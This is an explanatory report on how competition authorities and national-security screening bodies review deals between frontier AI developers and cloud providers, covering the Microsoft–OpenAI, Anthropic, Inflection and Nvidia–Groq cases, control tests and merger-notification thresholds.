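# National security and antitrust review of mergers between frontier AI developers and cloud providers

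## The companies, their deals and the two kinds of review

Governments review mergers between frontier AI developers and cloud providers under competition law and national security law. A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A cloud provider rents out computing capacity in its data centres, including the chips that train and run those models. The two kinds of company have been combining since 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, more often through shareholdings, contracts, licences and mass hirings than through outright purchase. Whether officials can examine such a deal depends heavily on its legal form and the nationality of the parties, neither of which is a good guide to how much power the deal transfers.

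### What each side brings

Compute is the specialised computing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Each customer request uses more compute, so a model costs more to run as more people use it.

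Few frontier AI developers own enough data centres to meet demand. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) says the company needs compute, distribution and capital to do so, and a large cloud provider can supply all three. Providers can help with distribution because many businesses already buy their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can add an AI model to the same account. The provider keeps a fee on each sale. Anthropic earned roughly 44% of its revenue through cloud providers between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026).

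In return, the provider gets a very large customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the company's October filing. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

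Cloud providers also learn from their partnerships with AI developers. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff found that the providers had received equity, shares of revenue, certain consultation and control rights, and confidential technical and business information. One provider described what it learned as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." Another wrote internally that it would learn to refine such models faster through a partnership than by waiting for its own to mature. FTC staff worried that a provider might use this knowledge against its own partner, limit other developers' access to compute, or make it slow and costly for the partner to leave. They did not find that any of this had broken the law, and the study was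 too narrow for a full economic or legal analysis. Some of the contracts have since become less restrictive.

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It also warned that the providers might put their own compute needs, or those of rival developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

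### Who supplies and who owns whom

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google and Alibaba are also cloud providers. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and also sell their partners' models.

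OpenAI's main supplier is Microsoft. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, its cloud, Azure, remains OpenAI's primary one, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. That licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve its products from any cloud. OpenAI had begun to spread its custom before then: Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, noted existing deals with Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's investment in OpenAI came with an agreement that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of computing capacity, Verdict reported. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

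That investment was part of a $122 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Most of Amazon's money was conditional at the time. Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion and holds roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relies on the Financial Times.

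The exact division of OpenAI's shares is less certain, because the company has not yet listed on a stock market. Microsoft holds about 27%, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's results. LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes a table that gives Microsoft 26.79%, the OpenAI Foundation 25.8%, SoftBank 11.66%, Amazon 4.66% and Nvidia 3.47%. The VC Corner pointed out that the table is labelled "estimated/reconstructed", so it may be inaccurate. The Microsoft and Amazon figures match the other reports, and Nvidia's is about what $30 billion buys at that valuation, but there is no similar check on SoftBank's. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Hof's *Anthropic goes public* (2026), and its filing should show the exact division.

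The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's commercial company (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), even though Microsoft appears to own slightly more of the company than the Foundation does.

Anthropic has more suppliers. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named AWS as its primary cloud provider and listed new agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for capacity in its Colossus data centres. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, which invested $5 billion in the company in November 2025.

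When Anthropic closed its stock-market listing on 20 November 2026, investors had bought 1.127 billion voting shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also owns notes that it could exchange for more shares. According to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus, full conversion would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a cap that Amazon chose not to waive limits the exchange. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders organised has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board.

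On paper, no cloud provider controls OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own part of both. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thinks the investors keep their stakes below the level of control only because larger ones would alarm regulators. Siegler's inference is plausible, but another explanation is that the founders wanted to keep control and had enough willing investors to insist on it. An authority would want to see the negotiating documents before choosing between the two explanations.

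### Five forms of deal

Deals between developers and the companies that supply their compute take five basic forms.

1. In a full takeover the buyer acquires the whole company, as SpaceX did in February 2026 when it bought xAI for $250 billion, a price that Tech Brew's *Mergers and X-quisitions* reports.
2. A minority stake gives the investor part of the equity and sometimes rights over decisions. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic is an example.
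3. A long-term compute contract commits the developer to rent capacity for years, as Anthropic has done with Amazon until 2036.
4. A licence combined with hiring gives the buyer the technology and the people and leaves the company itself behind. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of the start-up Inflection AI and hired most of its staff, including two of its founders.
5. In a joint venture the parties set up a new business together. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced one in January 2025, called Stargate, to build data centres in the United States.

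Real deals mix these forms. Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI combines a minority stake of about 5% with a compute contract, and the contract may well affect OpenAI's freedom of action more than the stake does. Such deals are awkward to review because merger law developed around transfers of shares and assets. A takeover plainly counts as a merger, while a supply contract on its own usually doesn't, however large it is. Most of the argument is about the forms in between. Britain's competition authority, for example, took more than a year to decide that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

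### What reviewers ask, and who they are

Merger control is the review of a deal by a competition authority, which can clear it, attach conditions or seek to stop it. The authority assesses whether the deal would weaken competition and so lead to higher prices, worse products or less innovation. A merger between two cloud providers removes a competitor directly. When a cloud provider buys a developer, one company supplies the other, so the usual concern is that the merged business might restrict rival developers' access to compute or steer cloud customers towards its own model. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, a former head of the US Department of Justice's antitrust division, has described a dominant provider favouring its own AI products through pricing, preferential compute, bundling or technical integration.

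Investment screening is a government's review of a deal for risks to national security, usually because the investor is foreign. Reviewers consider whether the investor could use its new position to copy model weights, read government customers' data, or threaten to cut off a service the state depends on. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, conducts the US reviews and does not consider a deal's effect on prices.

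Economists and lawyers run merger control, while ministers or committees of departments run investment screening. The economists and lawyers generally have to give reasons for their decisions, which companies can contest in court. The ministers and committees work partly from classified intelligence and publish little, so outsiders can seldom tell how strong the evidence in a case was.

| Regime | Who decides | Legal question | Purely domestic deals? |
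|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | The FTC or the Department of Justice investigates; a court normally decides whether to block | May the deal substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly? | Yes |
| CFIUS | The committee clears deals or sets conditions; only the President can prohibit one | Does the deal threaten to impair US national security? | No, it needs a foreign party |
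| EU merger control | European Commission | Would the deal significantly impede effective competition? | Yes, if it meets the EU thresholds |
| Screening by EU states | Each national government | Is the investment likely to affect security or public order? | Generally no, though some states also screen investors from elsewhere in the EU |
| UK merger control | Competition and Markets Authority | Would the deal substantially lessen competition in a UK market? | Yes |
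| UK National Security and Investment Act | A government minister, through the Cabinet Office | Does the deal create a risk to national security? | Yes, British buyers included |
| Chinese security review | An office under the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Commerce | Does the foreign investment affect, or might it affect, national security? | No |

A single deal can fall under both kinds of review. If a Japanese company with its own AI models bought an American frontier developer, the FTC or the Department of Justice would examine the loss of a competitor, and CFIUS would examine the foreign ownership. Clearance from one would not bind the other. If the buyer were American, CFIUS would have no role, but merger control would still apply. The Department of Justice is already making inquiries about one deal with no foreign buyer, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging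 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A deal can also avoid both kinds of review. This can happen when one American company agrees to rent another's data centres for ten years, because no shares change hands and no foreign party is involved. Ordinary antitrust law still forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, but an authority has to find the agreement and build a case against it, often after the companies have reorganised their businesses around it.

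### American deals and a foreign trigger

CFIUS can review a deal only if it involves a foreign party, and the largest AI combinations so far are mostly between American companies, including SpaceX and xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Anthropic and its two biggest cloud shareholders. The United States has a regular procedure for reviewing how such deals affect competition, but no matching one for security. Britain has a security procedure for them because its National Security and Investment Act covers domestic buyers.

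Foreign investors also hold stakes in the developers, though their role is secondary. Anthropic's backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026), and SoftBank is a large shareholder in OpenAI. CFIUS may have jurisdiction over holdings like these, depending on the rights that come with them. It might therefore be able to review a Gulf fund's small stake in a developer but have no authority over Amazon's much larger one.

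Congress drew the line at nationality because it built the system to deal with foreign governments that might use ownership to gain leverage, and an American company is already within reach of American courts, regulators and procurement officers. This reasoning covers some of the risks, but it applies less well to those that require no foreign owner, such as a thief copying weights from a badly guarded data centre or an army coming to rely on one supplier for its launches, satellites and AI.

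A foreign government may have clearer power than the US government to review a merger of two American companies on national security grounds. If the target has a business in Britain or France, the buyer may count as a foreign investor there, and the British Act does not require the buyer to be foreign. China examined Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its base to Singapore.

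## When a partnership, licence or hiring deal counts as a merger

Merger law applies only to mergers, so a reviewer first asks whether anyone has acquired control of a business. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer, supplies its compute and holds a licence to its models may have a great deal of power over it without a majority of the votes. British, European and American law treat that power differently.

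### Three tests

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. Legal control is a controlling interest, which usually means more than half of the votes. De facto control is the ability to decide a company's policy in practice without such a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to affect policy, for example by vetoing proposals, without being able to decide it. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial aims. Influence usually comes from votes and board seats, but it can also come from a supply contract or a loan.

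An investor's move to a higher level counts as a new merger, which the CMA can review separately. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) says that there is no "bright line" between the lower two levels and that officials have to judge the whole relationship case by case.

EU law defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". An investor has control if it can determine or block a company's strategic decisions, for instance by vetoing the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Under the European Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract can help create decisive influence, but only alongside a structural link such as a shareholding. China's Anti-Monopoly Law uses wording similar to "decisive influence".

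The EU threshold is therefore higher than material influence, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell between the two thresholds. In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether the investment came under EU merger rules, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Declines To Investigate Microsoft’s Mistral AI Deal*. By May, Fortune (2024) was reporting that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. The CMA was still working on its own inquiry.

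American law doesn't require control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire all or part of another's shares or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition, though it exempts shares bought solely for investment. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemicals company du Pont had broken this law with a 23% stake in General Motors, which bought du Pont's paints and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares between 1917 and 1919, and the government did not sue until 1949. A cloud provider with a minority stake in a developer that rents its data centres is in much the same position.

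The American test is the widest of the three for shareholdings. It is harder to apply to licences and hiring deals, because someone must have acquired an asset. An exclusive licence generally counts as an asset, since the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to others, but a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't. Employees are hard to classify as assets because they can resign whenever they like.

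### Why Britain investigated Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another undisclosed sum in October 2024. It received very few formal powers in exchange. Microsoft had the right to appoint a director under earlier agreements but never used it, and no longer had that right when the CMA investigated.

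On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public announcement. Two days later it said it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered all of them jobs. By the evening of 21 November, Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the board was being replaced. Microsoft seemed to have helped overturn a major board decision without holding a board seat. The CMA began to investigate on 8 December.

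The CMA could no longer review Microsoft's original 2019 investment in OpenAI, so Microsoft risked little by acknowledging during the inquiry that it had held material influence over OpenAI since that year. The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the material facts come out, whichever is later. Its staff had not pursued the 2019 deal because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. They looked again in February 2023, when Microsoft sent them a briefing note on its new agreements, and decided that Microsoft's level of control had not changed.

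The remaining question was whether Microsoft had since increased its influence to de facto control. The time limit reasonably spares companies from indefinite uncertainty, but it is poorly suited to young technology companies. When the CMA could have reviewed Microsoft's first stake, there was almost nothing to review, and ChatGPT did not appear until 2022.

### The evidence on control

The CMA examined three sources of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI: its investment and role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights over OpenAI's intellectual property. It read the contracts and both companies' internal documents. OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, but in September 2024 it made a further submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs. The published version omits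 what OpenAI said about those inputs.

The contracts' investment and governance terms gave Microsoft little beyond the usual protections for financial investors. But the documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. The CMA nevertheless concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. The board had not consulted Microsoft about the dismissal, and OpenAI's executives and staff had organised the petition for his return. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Microsoft could not have brought him back alone.

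Microsoft's position had also weakened by the end of the inquiry. In July 2024 it gave up the right it had acquired the previous December to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in a round that brought in outside investors, and it had a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks.

The evidence on compute was stronger. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had limited how OpenAI could sell its models and made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds.

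Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, excluding artificial general intelligence, and the contracts restricted how OpenAI could exploit its own technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI made a deal with Apple, connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive, and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

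On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. Because Microsoft's level of control had not risen, there was no new merger to review.

When the CMA explained its conclusion, it singled out OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft had announced that it would give up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate joint venture possible. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

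The published decision doesn't show whether the CMA would have found de facto control under the old terms, because the CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and blacked out most of the passages about pressure. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that some terms may have changed in response to the investigation. If so, the inquiry loosened Microsoft's hold without any finding against the company. But the companies made no binding promise to the CMA, so they remained free to tighten the terms again. The CMA could then reopen the question, since a later move to de facto control would be a new event with its own four-month limit.

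The decision dealt only with jurisdiction. The CMA did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition or met the other conditions for a British review, and it said its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

### The charge of political pressure

In January 2025 the British government, which wanted its regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The campaign group Foxglove pointed out that the CMA had spent more than a year on Microsoft and OpenAI before dropping the matter within weeks of Gurr's arrival. Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the outcome, but adds that the CMA may have been relieved not to use political capital on a contentious review.

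The CMA's explanation is that the case was complicated and the partnership kept changing, as recently as January 2025, but its procedure did nothing to dispel suspicion. *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA's case page, shows that it formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. The preceding 15 months were preliminary work, outside the statutory timetable.

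The evidence that political pressure influenced the CMA's decision is mostly timing, and the change to the compute contract explains the timing at least as well. The CMA's reasoning also follows the approach it took in its 2024 decisions, before the change of chair. Political pressure could still have affected how willing officials were to pursue a borderline case, but the redactions make that hard to check.

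### The relationship since March 2025

Microsoft's contractual hold on OpenAI has loosened further. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft received about 27%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The April 2026 terms ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud. Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing, is now also a shareholder in OpenAI.

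A finding of de facto control would therefore be harder to reach now than in 2025. A finding of material influence is still plausible. Under British guidance, an investor with more than 25% of the votes is presumed likely to have such influence, and OpenAI is still committed to giving Microsoft a very large amount of business.

### Four other British decisions

The CMA examined four more AI deals in 2024. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), on a deal with a French developer, sets out its approach to supply contracts. A compute or distribution contract can give the supplier material influence if the developer depends on it so heavily that the supplier can sway the developer's commercial policy. Officials look for exclusivity that locks the developer in and for terms that restrict its commercial freedom, such as having to get the supplier's consent. Microsoft had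 bought €15 million of Mistral's convertible bonds, and Mistral got most of its compute elsewhere, so the case was easy to decide.

Anthropic's partnerships were harder to classify. Amazon had invested $4 billion and become its primary cloud provider, and both Amazon and Google had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA said such rights could contribute to material influence, but it didn't need to decide whether Amazon had it, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the deal to qualify for review. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did decide the question for Google, which Alphabet owns, and found no material influence. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights.

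| Deal | Date of decision | Could the CMA review it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | Potential stake below 1%, no special voting rights or board seat, and a modest share of Mistral's compute |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, and it cleared the deal | The team, its know-how and a licence together made up a business; Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
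| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service in which the two had a combined UK share of 25% |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | No material influence: non-voting shares, no board seat, and non-exclusive compute and distribution contracts |

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* argued that the CMA's approach would catch only a handful of the cases in which a developer becomes dependent, and so risked treating companies in the same sector unequally. Computer Weekly reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, wrote that the Alphabet decision gave businesses and investors greater clarity. The decision did make clear that non-exclusive contracts help the parties, as the law firm Weil also concluded. But the CMA redacted the size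 of Google's stake and its share of Anthropic's compute, so investors cannot tell how much dependence would make a deal count as a merger.

The weight the CMA gave to exclusivity in its 2024 decisions looks less convincing now that the contracts are so large. Anthropic is free to buy compute from anyone, but its commitments to Google and Amazon already exceed $231 billion. A company with commitments on that scale is also unlikely to stay below the £70 million turnover threshold. Those decisions are therefore a poor guide to what the CMA would find if it examined a new investment by Google or Amazon.

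### When hiring a team is a merger

The Inflection decision extends the definition of a merger furthest of the five. Microsoft hired almost all of the start-up's staff and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but it bought no shares, and Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff, because each person had chosen to resign, no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and Inflection still controlled its own products.

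British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The Enterprise Act defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so it need not be a company. The leading case concerned SeaFrance, a failed ferry operator whose ships Eurotunnel had bought. The Supreme Court distinguished a business from "bare assets", which a buyer could equally have bought separately on the market. Officials therefore ask whether the buyer gained something extra because the assets had already been used together, and whether the old activity continues under the new owner.

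In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA found that the hiring counted as a merger. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects and shared ways of working that could continue developing consumer AI immediately. Models go out of date quickly, so the people who can improve them are the core of the business. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough on their own for the deal to count as a merger, and the licence strengthened the case.

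The contracts also weaken the claim that this was ordinary recruitment. Companies don't normally pay a competitor for permission to recruit its staff, but Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and made the job offers only once that agreement was in place. A separate agreement had some of the departing engineers provide technical support to Inflection for a transitional period.

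Inflection's British sales were too small to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used shares of visits to chatbot websites instead. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and reached a combined British share of 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5%. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, which the CMA could no longer review, thus helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's jurisdiction.

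The European Commission also concluded that the Inflection arrangements amounted to a merger. It never assessed their effects, because the member states that had asked it to take the case withdrew their requests.

### Nvidia and Groq

In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The reported price is $20 billion in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) and $17 billion in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

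Either figure is remarkably high for a licence that leaves Groq free to offer the same technology to others. The data firm PitchBook had valued all of Groq at $7 billion before the deal, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese account of the deal. Valuations from funding rounds can be well below what a buyer would pay, but Nvidia was presumably also paying for Groq's staff, a head start, or perhaps the removal of a rival.

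The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust review. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reports that officials opened the inquiry shortly after the deal and have sent Nvidia a formal request for information. They could fine the company but are unlikely to try to unwind the deal. They have reached no conclusion and may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

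Nvidia argues that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists and its engineers can work where they like. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, observes that all this could be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. Stanciuc expects the government to struggle because antitrust law generally depends on whether control has changed hands. The wording of the Clayton Act, however, suggests that the government would have to persuade a court that a non-exclusive licence and a group of new employees count as assets Nvidia acquired, but would not have to show control.

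The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act may offer an easier route. It requires companies to give notice of large mergers, and under one of its rules officials must disregard anything the parties did to avoid filing and judge the deal by its substance. Companies that fail to file face a daily fine, which would be consistent with reports that a fine is the likelier penalty. The best evidence in such a case would be the messages in which Nvidia's executives discussed why they preferred a licence to a purchase. The executives may have had innocent reasons. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or brand, and a buyer may also want to avoid a target's debts or close a deal quickly.

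The outcome will affect other companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was looking at whether companies had designed such deals to escape review, and 许 reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called them disguised mergers. Nvidia still plans to pay $6 billion for a licence to the models of the developer Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than 100 staff, according to an August 2026 headline linked from the same page.

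Under the Inflection reasoning, the CMA would find it easier than the Justice Department to treat the Groq deal as a merger, provided enough of the engineers moved and the deal had a sufficient connection with Britain.

### Signs of control in the contracts

The size of a shareholding is easy to find and often uninformative. In a partnership, licence or hiring deal, a reviewer should look for:

- Vetoes over the budget, the choice of chief executive, new share issues or a sale of the company. A veto over strategy can amount to decisive influence in the EU even if the stake is small.
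- Side letters. Google and Anthropic signed the first version of theirs in October 2022, and the CMA learned of the rights it contained only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.
- Exclusivity, rights of first refusal and minimum spending commitments in the compute contract. The reviewer needs to know what share of the developer's capacity comes from the investor, when the commitments end, and how long a move to another supplier's chips would take.
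- Any need for the investor's consent before the developer licenses its models, sells through another cloud or works with the investor's competitors.
- Financial dependence, including loans that the investor could withdraw, payments that it can hold back until the developer meets a condition, and notes that convert into voting shares.
- In a hiring deal, payments for waiving legal claims, bonuses that depend on the team moving together, and promises by the departing staff to keep the old company running for a while.

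The reviewer should then compare the contracts with what happened when the two companies wanted different things. OpenAI's success in finding new investors and other sources of compute counted against a finding of control, while the collaboration that fell through in 2023 supported one. The reviewer should be especially careful with terms that the parties rewrote after an inquiry began, because they may not last once it closes.

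## Which deals must be notified to competition authorities

A merger reaches a competition authority either because the companies notify it or because officials find it and call it in. Notification is compulsory in the United States and the EU above certain thresholds, and the companies may not close the deal until the review ends or a deadline passes. In Britain notification is voluntary, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to look for deals itself. The US thresholds depend mainly on the price of the deal, and the EU thresholds on the companies' revenue. Many AI companies are worth billions but have very little revenue, so some deals that must be notified in the United States do not have to be notified in the EU.

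### The American filing rules

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the buyer and the target must both notify the FTC and the Justice Department if the buyer will end up with more than $535.5 million of the target's voting shares or assets. If the buyer will end up with more than $133.9 million but no more than $535.5 million, they generally have to file only if one of them has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. These are the thresholds for 2026; the FTC adjusts them every year.

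Any outright purchase of a frontier developer would be far above these thresholds. Partnerships are more likely to escape them, because several exemptions suit the way cloud providers invest:

- Shares without votes need no filing, whatever they cost. Amazon and Google hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic.
- Notes that convert into voting shares need no filing until the investor converts them. The same goes for an option to buy a company, which needs a filing only when the holder exercises it.
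- An investor can buy up to 10% of the votes without filing if it does so "solely for the purpose of investment". One that wants a board seat or a say in strategy can't use this exemption, and officials are sceptical when a competitor claims to be passive.
- The purchase of a foreign company is exempt if that company has few assets and sales in the United States.

Contracts to rent computing capacity need no filing either.

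Filing starts a 30-day waiting period, during which one of the two agencies examines the deal. If the agency takes no action, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends. The agency can also end the period early, as the FTC did on 25 June 2026 for Elon Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, which makes networking hardware for AI data centres. Early termination is not an endorsement of the deal (PYMNTS, *FTC Clears Elon Musk’s Acquisition of AI Networking Startup Mesh*, 2026). The FTC publishes early terminations, but the filings are confidential.

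Officials who still have doubts after 30 days can issue a second request, a long demand for internal documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have complied, and gathering the material usually takes months. A buyer that hopes to avoid this can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives officials another 30 days to decide. To stop the deal, the agency has to go to court. Companies that close without filing, or before the waiting period ends, risk a fine of more than $50,000 a day.

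The Justice Department is trying to make second requests less burdensome. In July 2026 it introduced a model agreement on the timing of reviews, meant to focus investigations on the key issues early, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. It also began offering a "targeted" second request. Lawyers at Paul Weiss, writing in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, see a friendlier attitude to business than under the previous administration. A narrower request suits a simple deal but is riskier when a cloud provider buys a developer, because officials may not know at the start which of the many contracts between the two companies matter.

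### The expanded form and its defeat in court

In February 2025 the FTC replaced the HSR form with a much longer one. Companies had to describe where their businesses overlapped and whether they supplied each other. If there was an overlap or a supply relationship, they also had to list large contracts with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Antitrust officials would therefore have learned at the outset if, for example, a developer and the cloud provider buying it served the same military customer.

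The longer HSR form had been in use for about a year when a federal court in Texas struck down the rule behind it on 12 February 2026. The court held that the FTC had not shown the form to be "necessary and appropriate" for finding unlawful deals (National Law Review, *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form*, 2026). The FTC estimated that the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing. An appeals court refused on 19 March to suspend the ruling, and Dierking and Kocse (2026) expect the old form to remain the standard for the foreseeable future. The FTC has appealed, and it still accepts the longer form from companies that choose to use it, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*.

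The old HSR form has no question about defence or intelligence contracts. Officials can still request this information during the waiting period or in a second request, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* notes. But they now have to raise the question themselves, and the companies can decline to answer in the first 30 days.

### Turnover and share of supply in Europe

The EU and Britain use the following tests. A deal has to meet only one of the tests in its jurisdiction.

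| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU, main test | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two companies |
| EU, alternative test | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion; EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two companies; and, in each of at least three member states, combined turnover above €100 million and more than €25 million for each of at least two companies |
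| UK, turnover | The target has UK turnover above £100 million |
| UK, share of supply | The deal creates or increases a share of at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and one company has UK turnover above £10 million |
| UK, large companies | One company has at least a 33% share of some product or service and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a connection with the UK |

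The EU tests make an exception for companies that each earn more than two-thirds of their EU turnover in the same member state.

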